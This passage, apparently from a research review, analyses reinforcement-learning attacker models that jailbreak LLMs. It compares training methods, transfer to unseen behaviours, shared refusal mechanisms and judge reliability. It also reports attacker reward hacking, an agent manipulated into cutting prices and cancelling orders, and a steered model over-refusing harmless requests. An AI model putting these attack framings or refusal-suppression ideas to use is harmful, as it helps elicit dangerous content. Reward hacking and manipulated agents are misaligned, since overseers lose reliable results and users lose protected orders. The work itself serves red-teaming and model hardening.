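Burzyński and colleagues looked for the cause of PRBO's surprising failures and noticed that the attacker usually kept refusing to write attack prompts. It did so in 40 of the 48 single-behaviour PRBO runs, which include some on behaviours outside the main comparison, and none of those 40 had a full success in testing. In joint training, every PRBO attacker stopped refusing and reached a pass@1 of at least 50 per cent.

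They tested two explanations on one behaviour that the curriculum had elicited from gpt-oss-120b and PRBO had not. If the attacker's refusals were the obstacle, an attacker already trained not to refuse should have succeeded. Three such attackers never refused, but only one had any full successes, in about 8 per cent of its attempts. Refusals therefore can't be the whole problem, although removing them may have helped a little.

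The other explanation was batch size. Single-behaviour training used only 64 attempts per step, while joint training used 256 spread over several behaviours, and a larger batch gives a steadier estimate of how to change the attacker. With the single-behaviour group raised to 256 attempts, all three attackers still refused at least 97 per cent of the time and had no full successes.

The most informative of those three runs lasted 200 steps, the same as a joint run against gpt-oss-120b, so it also made about 51,000 attempts. All of them went to a single behaviour, whereas the joint attacker made about 6,400 attempts at each of its eight. The joint attackers learned to elicit most of the behaviours on the list, but the single-behaviour attacker still refused every time. This is only one run on one hard behaviour, but it suggests that the joint attackers did not succeed simply because they had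 more practice.

The remaining explanation is something about the mixture of behaviours. The easier ones may have given the attacker an early reason to cooperate and then some prompts worth adapting, as the natural-curriculum hypothesis would predict. Prakash and Buvanesh saw a similar pattern in path-finding puzzles, where adding easier examples worked and more elaborate rewards did not. One of those rewards used a helper model to judge whether each step brought the solution closer. Even when the helper could solve the hard puzzle about 85 per cent of the time, and around 60 per cent of steps received some signal, the model being trained solved none of the hard puzzles. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helper was too unlike that model to judge its steps usefully. In both cases, the model did not succeed just because its reward varied between attempts.

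The PRBO formula suggests a more specific reason, although Burzyński and colleagues did not test it. A bland prompt gets much the same reply from the original target and the compliant copy, so its penalty is close to zero. A prompt that makes only the copy answer a dangerous request gets a large penalty, because the original would almost certainly have refused. An attacker trained on one hard behaviour might therefore do better at first by writing bland prompts, and refusing to write an attack produces a very bland prompt. Attacks that elicit easier behaviours would get smaller penalties.

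This explanation fits an odd detail in the results. When the attacker refuses, its refusal still goes to the target as the prompt, and the target sometimes replies with part of the prohibited information. The published averages imply that at least ten of the 40 refusing attackers got partial answers this way. But the explanation doesn't account for PRBO's failure on some behaviours that direct training readily elicited from gpt-oss-120b. For those behaviours, the penalty for a real attack should have been smaller.

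Poorly chosen settings may also have contributed. Burzyński and colleagues tuned PRBO on a single behaviour against Gemma. Of the 17 settings they report, 15 produced no full successes, one succeeded in under 1 per cent of attempts, and the best succeeded in 20 per cent. Because they trained only one attacker per setting, the best result may partly reflect luck. They acknowledge that other settings might work better for single behaviours, but the ones they chose worked in all six joint runs.

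### How comparable the two experiments are

In the PRBO row of the table, success on Gemma is 2 per cent with single-behaviour training and 60 per cent with joint training, but these averages don't show that joint training helps with the behaviours that were hard for single-behaviour training. The 2 per cent is an average over four behaviours chosen because they were hard, and the 60 per cent is an average over 39 drawn at random. A joint attacker could fail completely on all four hard behaviours and still average more than 90 per cent over the full list of 47.

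Burzyński and colleagues also trained separate attackers against gpt-oss-120b on the four behaviours they had chosen as hard for Gemma, which gives a partial check on how much the choice of behaviours mattered. Direct training succeeded in 86 to 91 per cent of attempts on three of them, slightly ahead of the curriculum, but failed completely on the fourth, where the curriculum reached 71 per cent. On the four behaviours chosen as hard for gpt-oss-120b, direct training had succeeded on only one. Much of direct training's apparent improvement in joint training against this target could therefore come from being tested on easier behaviours.

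By contrast, PRBO's separate attackers scored no more than 0.1 per cent on any of these four extra behaviours, so the difficulty of the behaviours can't explain PRBO's failure there. PRBO's improvement in joint training is therefore more convincing than direct training's, at least for gpt-oss-120b.

The curriculum's twelve wins also depend on the choice of behaviours. Burzyński and colleagues wanted cases with almost no reward at the start because the curriculum is designed for them. That is a sensible way to test the method, but it doesn't show that a tester with an ordinary list should prefer the curriculum. On the extra behaviours, its advantage over direct training was that it never failed completely, and on the random list PRBO beat it against both targets.

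The methods also started from different attackers, because only those used for direct training were first prepared not to refuse. Without that preparation, they often learned nothing in single-behaviour runs. The curriculum worked without it, presumably because the first version of the target was so compliant that almost any cooperative prompt earned a reward. Direct training therefore differs from the other methods in both its reward and its starting attacker, which affects any comparison between them.

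Three runs are also too few to settle the smaller differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that it takes about 16 runs of each method to demonstrate a gain of 5 percentage points, and about 100 to demonstrate a gain of 2 points. These estimates assume the variation between runs measured in that work, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain. With the same variation, two runs of each method would be enough for the 16-point gap between PRBO and the curriculum on Gemma. Their 8.5-point gap on gpt-oss-120b would need about six, and the 2-point gap between direct training and the curriculum about 90.

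Attackers may well vary more than that. On the one Gemma behaviour where the curriculum did best, its three attackers finished between 40 and 63 per cent. Three runs can't measure this variation reliably either. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, compared results from 3 and 20 runs. On two tasks the estimated uncertainty was wider with 20 runs, because the three runs had happened to agree. The ordering of the methods on Gemma, with PRBO and the curriculum well above direct training, is fairly secure, but the differences on gpt-oss-120b could easily change with more runs.

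All the joint attackers trained on the same eight behaviours, a limitation that more runs would not address. If one of the eight was an especially useful starting point for Gemma, all the PRBO and curriculum runs would have benefited from it. Another draw of eight behaviours could produce quite different results.

A matched experiment would use one list of eight behaviours, perhaps four easy and four hard. For each method, the researchers would train one attacker on the whole list and a separate attacker on each behaviour, all from the same starting model. The joint attacker would get as many attempts as the eight separate ones combined, so that each behaviour received the same amount of practice. The researchers would then compare the two kinds of attacker on each behaviour, using the same judge, and repeat everything with several different lists. They could also train an attacker on the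 hard behaviours alone to test the natural-curriculum hypothesis.

Many research groups could afford this comparison. Five runs of each method on one list and one target would require 120 separate attackers, costing $6,000 at $50 each, and 15 joint attackers, costing about the same at $400 each. The $400 allows for twice as many attempts as the joint runs on Gemma needed. The total of $12,000 is close to the roughly $11,000 that the study's 162 main attackers would have cost at its quoted prices. Each further list would cost another $12,000, so the researchers would have to choose between more lists and more runs.

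### What the two approaches cost

The figures of $50 for a single-behaviour run and $200 for a joint one are approximate. In the accounts of Burzyński and colleagues, a curriculum run on one behaviour cost $68 if it ran alone on the hardware and about $45 if three runs shared it. Generating the target's replies was the largest expense. A comparable PRBO run cost about $70, partly because the judge had to score two replies to each prompt. Preparing the compliant copies of both targets cost another $35 in total, but every later run could reuse them.

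A joint run costs as much as four separate ones, so a tester interested in only two or three behaviours saves nothing by combining them. Joint training saves more as the number of behaviours grows, because testing a trained attacker on another behaviour costs only about 53 cents. Testing on all 47 cost about $25, bringing the total for training and testing a joint attacker to $225.

Those prices hold only if the run works. Against Gemma, all three joint PRBO runs worked, so each $200 run produced an attacker that succeeded in about 60 per cent of held-out attempts. Only one of the three direct runs made any real progress, so a working attacker cost about $600, and it averaged only 21 per cent. Direct training is the simplest method to set up, but it may be the most expensive against a target that refuses almost everything.

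A developer with access to the target's parameters could reasonably start with a joint PRBO run and test the resulting attacker on the whole list. It could then train a separate curriculum attacker, for about $50, for each serious behaviour that the joint attacker failed to elicit. The developer shouldn't treat such a failure as evidence that the target is safe, because separate curriculum attackers elicited all four hard behaviours from Gemma after about 5,100 attempts at each had failed.

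## Transfer to behaviours of a different kind

The 39 behaviours that Burzyński and colleagues held out of training differed from the eight trained ones mainly in the substance they named. Psychologists who study learning distinguish near transfer, which is success at new tasks that closely resemble the practised ones, from far transfer, which is success at tasks of a different form.

Many prohibited behaviours take other forms. A target that writes malware produces a program, and one that helps with fraud might produce a persuasive letter. A data leak requires no dangerous knowledge, because the target only has to reveal data it already has or send it to the wrong place. A developer who wants to test for a newly discovered kind of failure needs an attacker capable of far transfer, and success on a fortieth substance is weak evidence of that capability.

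Held-out behaviours can be roughly ordered by their distance from the trained ones, although there is no accepted scale for this distance. The closest are variants of the trained behaviours, followed by different requests from the same categories, and then requests from categories absent from training.

### Variants of the same task

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, studied a target that manages things like bank accounts and messages through software tools. The attacker, which has no tools, tries to talk the target into a prohibited action. A program checks whether the target took the action, so success does not depend on a judge's opinion. They trained one attacker on 70 tasks and tested it on 41 others, where it succeeded in 67.0 per cent of attempts, against 1.7 per cent for the same model before training.

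The tasks were closely related, however. Nellessen and Kachman wrote scenarios by hand and expanded them into 575 variants by rewording them and swapping details, such as a passport number for a social security number. They split the tasks by difficulty, so variants of one scenario could appear in both training and testing. They also chose test tasks on which the untrained attacker almost always failed, which guaranteed it a low score. The result is good evidence that skill carries over from moderately hard tasks to very hard ones of the same type.

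Even this near transfer was uneven across tasks. With ten attempts per task, the trained attacker's success rate rose only to 80.4 per cent. If it had a 67 per cent chance on every task, it would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts. It must therefore have failed almost every time on about a fifth of the tasks. The tasks it could solve took only 1.3 attempts on average.

### New requests from familiar categories

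Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, used a more varied list, the public benchmark JailbreakBench. It contains 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, including writing a phishing email and cheating in an online exam. They used six behaviours from each category for training (60 in total) and held out the other four for testing (40 in total). For each target, they trained one attacker on all 60 training behaviours. They counted a behaviour as elicited if an automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the reply to any of 512 attempts above 0.8 out of 1.

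One of their targets was a Llama model hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that tends to make the model produce nonsense instead of harmful answers. The attacker elicited 62 per cent of the trained behaviours and 72 per cent of the held-out ones from this model. The table gives the results for all eight targets, alongside those for the untrained attack method that Limbach and colleagues started from, which ran with slightly different settings.

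| Target | Trained behaviours: before training | Trained behaviours: after | Held-out behaviours: before training | Held-out behaviours: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57% | 88% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 87% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a harm detector | 33% | 55% | 30% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 73% | 50% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers with a harm detector | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
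| Latent adversarial training | 17% | 55% | 23% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 12% | 57% | 23% | 53% |

Oddly, the attacker did better on behaviours it had never practised than on those it was trained on against six of the eight targets. Limbach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the held-out behaviours being slightly easier, since other attack methods also scored higher on them. Across the eight targets, most of those methods averaged two to four percentage points more on the held-out behaviours, while the trained attacker averaged six points more. The rest of the difference could easily be chance. Against circuit breakers, for example, the attacker succeeded on 37 of the 60 training behaviours (62 per cent) and 29 of the 40 held-out ones (72 per cent), so four fewer successes on the held-out behaviours would have removed the gap.

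Training raised the average on the held-out behaviours from about 37 per cent to 70 per cent, a gain at least as large as on the trained behaviours. The attacker had apparently not just memorised prompts for the 60 requests it was trained on.

Two features of the measurement make this transfer look stronger than it may be. First, the attacker gets 512 attempts at each behaviour, so the rates can be high even if few attempts succeed, and they are not comparable with the pass@1 figures of Burzyński and colleagues. Second, the judge, StrongREJECT, had also supplied the scores for training. When Limbach and colleagues scored the held-out behaviours with a different judge, the average rose only from 60 to 70 per cent, and against circuit breakers from 50 to 60. The second judge was more lenient, which left less room for improvement, but the attacker may also have learned what StrongREJECT in particular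 rewards. Human checks also lowered the scores, though the trained attacker still had a clear lead.

For every held-out request, the training set included six other requests from the same category. The experiment shows that one attacker can cover a wide range of harms, but it doesn't test what happens when a category is missing from the training set.

### When the target is new as well

Limbach and colleagues then tested the attackers on behaviours and target models left out of training. The attackers matched or beat every other method. They did best when the new target was about as hard to attack as the one used in training. Attackers trained on weakly defended models did poorly against strongly defended ones, and vice versa.

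Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model that its provider protects with an undisclosed content filter. An attacker trained against GLM itself elicited 85 per cent of behaviours within 128 attempts, compared with 92.5 per cent for one trained against Qwen2.5-32B and 27.5 per cent for the untrained method. The researchers suspect that the Qwen-trained attacker learned more because Qwen is easier to attack, so the attacker earned rewards more often. If the test used the 40 held-out behaviours, as the percentages suggest, the two trained attackers were only three behaviours apart, so it is safer to conclude that an attacker can succeed against GLM without training on it than that training on Qwen works better.

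A new target can also cancel the benefit of training. Nellessen and Kachman's attacker was trained against a Qwen model. On the same 41 held-out tasks, it succeeded in 57.8 per cent of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against GPT-5 Nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3 Haiku, it succeeded in at most 1 per cent, slightly less than an untrained attacker with a prompt that suggested strategies. Because the tasks were the same, the failures must come from the change of target. If a test changes both the behaviours and the target, and includes no result on the original target, readers cannot tell which change caused a failure.

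The gain from training measured on Gemini also depends on which prompt the untrained attacker receives. The untrained attacker succeeded in 28.3 per cent of attempts when its prompt suggested strategies, but in 40.7 per cent when the prompt only stated the goal. Training therefore added 28 points over the first baseline or 15 over the second.

### Categories left out of training

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on nine content policies and tested it on four others. Each policy describes a whole class of unsafe content. The attacker writes many prompts for a policy, and training teaches it to prefer the ones that worked. Success rates rose two- to fourfold on both groups of policies, so a substantial part of what the attacker learned was useful for categories it was not trained on.

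This test was easier than eliciting a stated behaviour because any violation of the policy counted. For instance, an attacker told to violate a policy on crime could choose whichever crime the target was most willing to discuss, without needing to succeed on the serious requests that a developer might care about most.

Hu and colleagues also found that the attacker's success on the four unseen policies fell when it was trained on more than about 3,000 examples per policy. They interpret this as the attacker overfitting to the nine trained policies.

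*RedTWIZ* (2025) reports a smaller gain. Its attacker is a fixed language model, and a small trained network adjusts the model's output at each turn of a conversation. In one comparison, this steering raised success from 51 to 57.25 per cent on cybersecurity goals that the network had not trained on. Steering never added more than 5.5 points in the main tests against four targets, so the small gain on new goals may reflect a weak training method rather than difficulty in transferring what the network had learned.

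GPT-Red, OpenAI's large-scale attacker, has passed some tests outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents too, and cancelling another customer's order. These goals differ from the listed examples of its training goals, which include stealing data and deleting files. But Wallace and colleagues didn't test an untrained attacker on the same machine, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from training.

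In another test, Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, on ten new data-theft scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training clearly helped, but data theft was one of the goals GPT-Red had practised, so the test covered a familiar kind of behaviour in new settings.

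### From insults to malware

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the clearest test of far transfer. Twelve of their 15 training goals involved offensive, threatening or sexual language, such as insults, slurs and bullying. The other three were getting the target to ignore its rules in general, to produce Windows 10 product keys, and to produce harmless text strings for testing antivirus software. The new goals were mostly about code and included malware, an exploit for a common web-programming tool, hidden control characters that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that import nonexistent software packages.

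The last of these is a different type of failure. A model has no reason to refuse a request for a Ruby program, and when it invents a package, it does so by mistake. An attacker that has learned to get past refusals may have learned nothing about provoking mistakes.

Padmakumar and colleagues selected the version of their attacker that performed best on the trained goals. Its attacks succeeded 85 per cent of the time on those goals, compared with 33.89 per cent for the untrained model. On the new goals, its attacks succeeded 29.35 per cent of the time, compared with 20.87 per cent for the untrained model. Training therefore raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points on the trained goals and about 8 on the new ones.

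A different version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8 per cent on the new goals. Its gain of 17 points was double that of the selected version, which had trained against a Gemma model. Performance on trained goals was therefore a poor predictor of which attacker would transfer best, although some of the difference may be luck because there were only a few versions to compare.

Padmakumar and colleagues measured success differently on the trained and new goals, so the results don't by themselves show that most of the attacker's skill was specific to its training goals. For the trained goals, a large language model judged each reply using a rubric of five yes-or-no questions. The attacker's rewards during training had come from rubrics of the same kind, so it could have learned to satisfy rubrics in particular. For the new goals, they used the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for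 testing language models. These detectors mostly search for fixed patterns in the text.

The detectors make errors in both directions. The malware detector only checks whether the reply contains code, because deciding whether a program is malicious is very hard to automate. It counts a harmless script as a success and misses malicious code in languages it has no patterns for. The same detectors scored the untrained attacker, so comparing it with the trained attacker on new goals is fair. But the gains of 51 points on trained goals and 8 on new goals come from different measures, so we can't use them to work out how much skill was lost between the two.

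Another problem arose before each attack, when a separate language model turned the plain description of a goal into specific examples for the attacker to pursue and sometimes changed what the goal required. For one type of data leak, the detector looked for an image whose web address contained private information, but the attacker's instructions did not make clear that an image was needed. Both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero on some goals for this reason, which pulls the average gain towards zero whatever the attacker has learned. If two goals out of six were affected, for example, an average gain of 8.5 points would mean a gain of nearly 13 points on the other four.

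Success on the trained goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some new goals peaked earlier and then fell. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been overfitting to its training goals after the first pass. The change in scoring can't explain the decline, because the detectors were the same throughout. Hu and colleagues saw a similar decline with a different training method.

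A developer who wants the attacker to transfer to behaviours of a different kind should decide when to stop training by testing it on categories left out of training. New prompts for the trained goals would not test this kind of transfer. The final measurement would need a second set of unseen categories, because a score used to choose the stopping point is no longer an independent test.

### One goal at a time

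Before training on many goals, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a separate attacker on each of three goals: terminal control characters, a leak of personal data and malware. The reward came directly from the garak detectors. Success rates usually rose, but some attackers were reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what the researchers wanted. When the instructions contained an example attack, an attacker might copy it. The malware attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described script, because any code satisfied the detector.

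Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the attacker trained on many goals, and its attacks were more detailed. They credit the detailed instructions and the varied rubrics. But they changed both the number of goals and the judge, and either change could explain the results. A trick that fools one detector is unlikely to satisfy 15 rubrics, and a rubric with specific questions about a reply is also harder to fool than a search for code. To separate the two explanations, they would have to train single-goal attackers with the rubrics.

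### How rarely researchers test far transfer

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 leave whole categories of behaviour out of an attacker's training. *TROJail* (2025), which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, reports "out-of-domain" results, and *Not All Turns Matter* uses a similar label. In both, the new domain is a new target model, so the results measure cross-target transfer. Most of the direct evidence on new kinds of behaviour comes from Hu and colleagues and Padmakumar and colleagues. Both find that transfer occurs and that long training can reduce it, but they differ on how much transfer occurs, and their measurements are too different for an average to be informative.

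JailbreakBench would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one attacker on requests from all ten categories and another on nine, with the same total number of attempts, then compare the two on four held-out requests from the omitted category. The requests and the judge would be identical, so neither could explain a difference in success. Four requests are too few to judge any one category, but repeating the test for each category would give 40. Training each of the 11 attackers three times would take 33 runs, or roughly $6,600 at Burzyński and colleagues' price of about $200 for a joint run.

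## What an attacker carries over from one behaviour to another

An attacker that succeeds on behaviours it never practised must have learned something general, but its success rate doesn't show what it learned. Four explanations fit most of the published results.

Training an attacker on one behaviour may help it elicit another for several reasons. The attacker is usually a safety-trained model itself, so it may have learned little more than to stop refusing the testing task. It may have learned ways of asking that work across many topics. The target may refuse many kinds of request through one internal mechanism, so whatever disables it for one topic also disables it for others. Or the attacker may have learned the peculiarities of the target or judge it trained with. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions about where the attacker will be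 useful.

| What the attacker learned | Where it should help | Where the benefit should vanish |
|---|---|---|
| To accept the testing task | Any behaviour, against any target | In a comparison with an attacker that already accepts the task |
| Ways of asking that do not depend on topic | Requests of a similar form, probably against several targets | On behaviours of another form, such as a data leak |
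| How to get past a refusal mechanism shared across topics | Anything this target refuses | On failures that involve no refusal, such as an invented software package |
| Weaknesses of one target or judge | New behaviours, with the same target and judge | With another target or judge |

### Willingness to write attacks

Burzyński and colleagues prepared an attacker for direct training with a little fine-tuning, which cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 91.8 to 1.6 per cent and changed its answers to harmless ones only slightly. Its results therefore come close to showing the effect of willingness alone. Without any reward for successful attacks, this model could already elicit many behaviours from gpt-oss-120b, but willingness was not enough against Gemma.

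Against gpt-oss-120b, the published figures are pass@128 for the merely willing attacker and pass@1 for the joint attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from willingness.

On held-out tasks, training Nellessen and Kachman's attacker cut refusals from 66.8 to 10.0 per cent of attempts and raised success from 1.7 to 67.0 per cent. If refused attempts never succeed, the untrained attacker succeeded in about 5 per cent of the attempts that did not end in a refusal. At that rate, fewer refusals alone would have raised its overall success rate to a little under 5 per cent. By this rough calculation, most of the gain must have come from better attacks, whichever of the two models had been refusing.

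Willingness could nevertheless spread easily from one behaviour to others. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward two small models for complying with harmful requests from a single category. The models then complied in every other category too, where their responses averaged about 4.6 on a five-point harmfulness scale, only slightly below their scores in the category they had trained on. The main exception was training on privacy requests. These models were answering harmful requests, as a target would, but training an attacker on any one behaviour could well remove its own refusals just as broadly. Success on held-out behaviours is therefore poor evidence of attacking skill until researchers subtract what a merely willing attacker achieves.

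### Ways of asking that suit many topics

Burzyński and colleagues also read the prompts of attackers that had each trained on a single substance. Although trained separately, many of these attackers came to use the same general approach of giving the target an expert role and presenting the request as teaching or research. In one run that the researchers followed from start to finish, the attacker began with openly hostile scenarios and moved towards academic ones as the target became more likely to refuse.

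This convergence could mean that the approach doesn't depend on the topic, but it has other possible causes. All the attackers started from the same Qwen model. Prompts that asked for fiction or jokes earned no reward, which left fewer approaches to choose from. Every request also had the same form, so the prompts don't show whether the approach would help with something like a data leak.

Attackers may also learn to ask for complete answers. Burzyński and colleagues' figures for Gemma with weakened refusals imply that a single attempt at any of the four hard behaviours had only about a 13 to 27 per cent chance of a perfect score. This target rarely refused, so most attempts presumably fell short because the answers lacked some of the required detail. An attacker that learned to ask for more detail about one substance could use the same skill, which is unrelated to refusals, on another.

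*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, describes a public competition held that year that covered more varied behaviours, though the attackers were people. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, which ranged from disclosing a patient's medical records to making an illegal purchase. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and most of the successful attacks suited one particular behaviour and model.

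The organisers looked for the exceptions by comparing the texts of successful single-message attacks and linking those that were nearly identical but aimed at different behaviours. Some of the clusters covered at least five behaviours and two models. One template, with a space for the harmful request, worked on 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

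A reusable template is still weaker evidence of behaviour transfer than a trained attacker's success on new behaviours, partly because the clusters contain only successes. Even a template that works only one time in 20, close to the competition's average for attacks made directly in chat, would succeed at least once on about 18 of the 44 behaviours if participants tried it ten times on each. The organisers also picked the widest-ranging templates after the event, from a very large collection. With a trained attacker, researchers choose the held-out behaviours in advance and count the failures too.

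The more basic difference is that when one template elicits several behaviours, it shows that the targets have a weakness common to those behaviours, but not that an attacker learned to elicit some of them by practising on others.

To test whether a trained attacker has learned more than a template, researchers can take a prompt that worked for one behaviour, substitute a second behaviour, and compare its success rate with that of the prompt the attacker writes for the second behaviour. If the rates are the same, a fixed template could have replaced the attacker.

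### A refusal mechanism shared across topics

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations produced by harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that one direction (a particular pattern of change in those numbers) controlled refusal in each model. Erasing it sharply reduced refusals across the 100 varied requests in JailbreakBench, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

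A mechanism like this would explain behaviour transfer if prompts can affect it. At least some prompts can. Arditi and colleagues found that optimised suffixes of the kind made by Zou and colleagues suppress the refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that the direction behind refusals of harmful requests was much the same across tasks. However, erasing it reduced the refusal rate only from 68 to 20 per cent.

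Later work by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that each control refusal and barely affect one another. Prompt suffixes optimised to suppress one of these directions jailbroke the model 36 per cent of the time. An attacker might therefore learn to suppress one part of the mechanism and still fail on requests whose refusal depends on another part.

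*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the parts correspond to topics by computing a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were related but distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, but erasing them had much more varied effects. In Gemma, erasing the direction for any single kind of refusal removed at most 14 per cent of refusals on a mixed set of requests, while erasing one computed from all 11 kinds together removed 81 per cent. The corresponding figures were 39 and 70 per cent for Llama, and 74 and 87 per cent for Qwen.

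Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, and that each kind also has features of its own. If prompts act on the core as these edits do, an attacker trained on a varied list should transfer better than one trained on a single category, because only the varied list would push it towards what the categories have in common. The experiment was not designed to test this, and prompts may work quite differently from edits.

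Features outside the core can matter too. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of harm in three models, then subtracted the part that matched a general harm direction. In Qwen, adding what remained for hate and harassment raised the rate at which the model judged harmless requests harmful by 61 percentage points, but the model refused only 1 per cent of those requests. Adding what remained for illegal activity raised the rate of harmful judgements by just 5 points and led the model to refuse 7 per cent of requests. The categories with the most effect on refusal also differed between models, so an attacker's ability to move between categories may depend on the target.

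The Qwen result also shows that judging a request harmful is different from refusing it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly unrelated in GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. A prompt can therefore succeed by making a request look harmless or by suppressing the refusal of a request that still looks harmful. I expect the second method to carry over to more behaviours, because an innocent purpose that is convincing for one topic may make no sense for another.

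In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the parameters that several models relied on to produce harmful answers in one category, at most about one parameter in 100,000. Removing them also sharply reduced harmful answers in other categories, even in models that could no longer refuse. Harmful answers in different categories thus seem to depend on some of the same parameters, which gives a prompt another way, besides its effect on refusal, to have similar effects across topics.

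Comparisons between models are also consistent with a shared mechanism, but they are weaker evidence. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) found that the replies of 79 models to requests in any one category helped predict how often jailbreaks would succeed in the others. Even replies to harmless requests helped. However, a model with little safety training will probably be easy to jailbreak in every category, whether or not its refusals share a mechanism.

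How much is shared may also depend on how developers train the target. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove by erasing a single direction. Results from older open models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones.

Almost all of this evidence comes from editing models, whereas the attackers only write prompts. A more direct test would record the target's activations while a trained attacker tries to elicit practised and held-out behaviours. If successful prompts for both kinds of behaviour suppress the same directions, and failed prompts do not, that would make the case for the shared mechanism much stronger.

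### Weaknesses of one target or one judge

Some of what attackers learn works only on certain targets, since Nellessen and Kachman's attacker almost always failed against three of the five other models they tried. In the 2025 competition, attacks carried over especially well between models from the same developer, and attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too.

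A developer testing one particular model benefits from finding a weakness specific to that model, and an attacker that exploits it on new behaviours has achieved real behaviour transfer. Exploiting a weakness in the judge doesn't help the developer. An attacker that learned to elicit impressive but useless answers would appear to succeed on every new behaviour for as long as the judge stayed the same.

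Burzyński and colleagues checked their judge by having five other language models rescore 1,024 replies. The other models agreed with its verdicts on success or failure in 77.7 to 89.6 per cent of cases. When the original judge scored the same replies twice, it gave the same verdict in 92.9 per cent of cases. Most of the other judges gave Gemma's replies higher scores than the original judge did, which is evidence against the idea that attackers had succeeded against Gemma by fooling the original judge. All five gave lower scores to the replies of gpt-oss-120b. The original judge was also gpt-oss-120b, so it may have favoured its own replies, and the success rates against that target are probably somewhat too high.

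This check used replies from attackers trained on one behaviour each, so it did not cover held-out behaviours. Limbach and colleagues scored held-out behaviours with a second judge and found a smaller gain, so some of what their attacker learned may be specific to one judge.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could train ten attackers, each on requests from one JailbreakBench category, and test every attacker on held-out requests from all ten categories. Kabir and Tiganj's experiment had a similar design but used targets instead of attackers. The baseline would be an eleventh attacker, trained only to accept the task and given the same number of attempts as the others.

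If the ten attackers did no better than the baseline, they would have learned only willingness. If they beat it by a similar margin in every category, they would have learned something that applies to harmful requests in general. If the margin shrank as the categories became less alike, that would suggest they had learned ways of asking that suit only certain kinds of request. Helm and colleagues found that categories whose requests had similar meanings also drew similar patterns of behaviour from their models, so similarity in meaning is a rough measure of how alike two categories are.

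The grid would also need some behaviours that involve no refusal. An attacker that had only learned to get past refusals should have no advantage on these. The researchers could then test the attackers against a copy of the target that rarely refuses. Any advantage over the baseline that remained against this copy would come from asking for better answers.

Swapping the target requires two sets of attackers, each trained against a different target and tested against both. With only one set, a fall in success might mean that the second target was harder to attack. If each set did well against the target it was trained against and badly against the other, most of what it had learned would be specific to that target.

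A test with a different judge can start by having a second model rescore saved replies, which takes little compute. A stronger test would train more attackers with the second judge and have both judges score every attacker. Human experts should still grade a sample, because two language models can make the same mistake.

The grid would take 30 runs, three for each of the ten attackers, and would cost about $6,000 if each run cost as much as one of Burzyński and colleagues' joint runs. Using two targets and two judges would raise this to 120 runs and about $24,000. A group with less money could start with the baseline attacker and the second scoring of saved replies, which need almost no new training.

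## Keeping the attacker's range wide, and using it to harden models

An attacker can succeed on every behaviour it was trained to elicit and still use only one method of attack. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such attackers because it makes attacks that have already worked more likely. Researchers call this narrowing "collapse". It can be a loss of coverage, where the attacker elicits only a few of the behaviours, usually the easy ones, or a loss of variety, where it attacks all of them in much the same way.

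Loss of variety may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a target will give a particular answer, since one working prompt is enough to show that it will. It matters more if the developer then trains the target to resist the attacks, because a target trained to refuse thousands of copies of one approach may learn little about refusing others.

### Why attackers collapse

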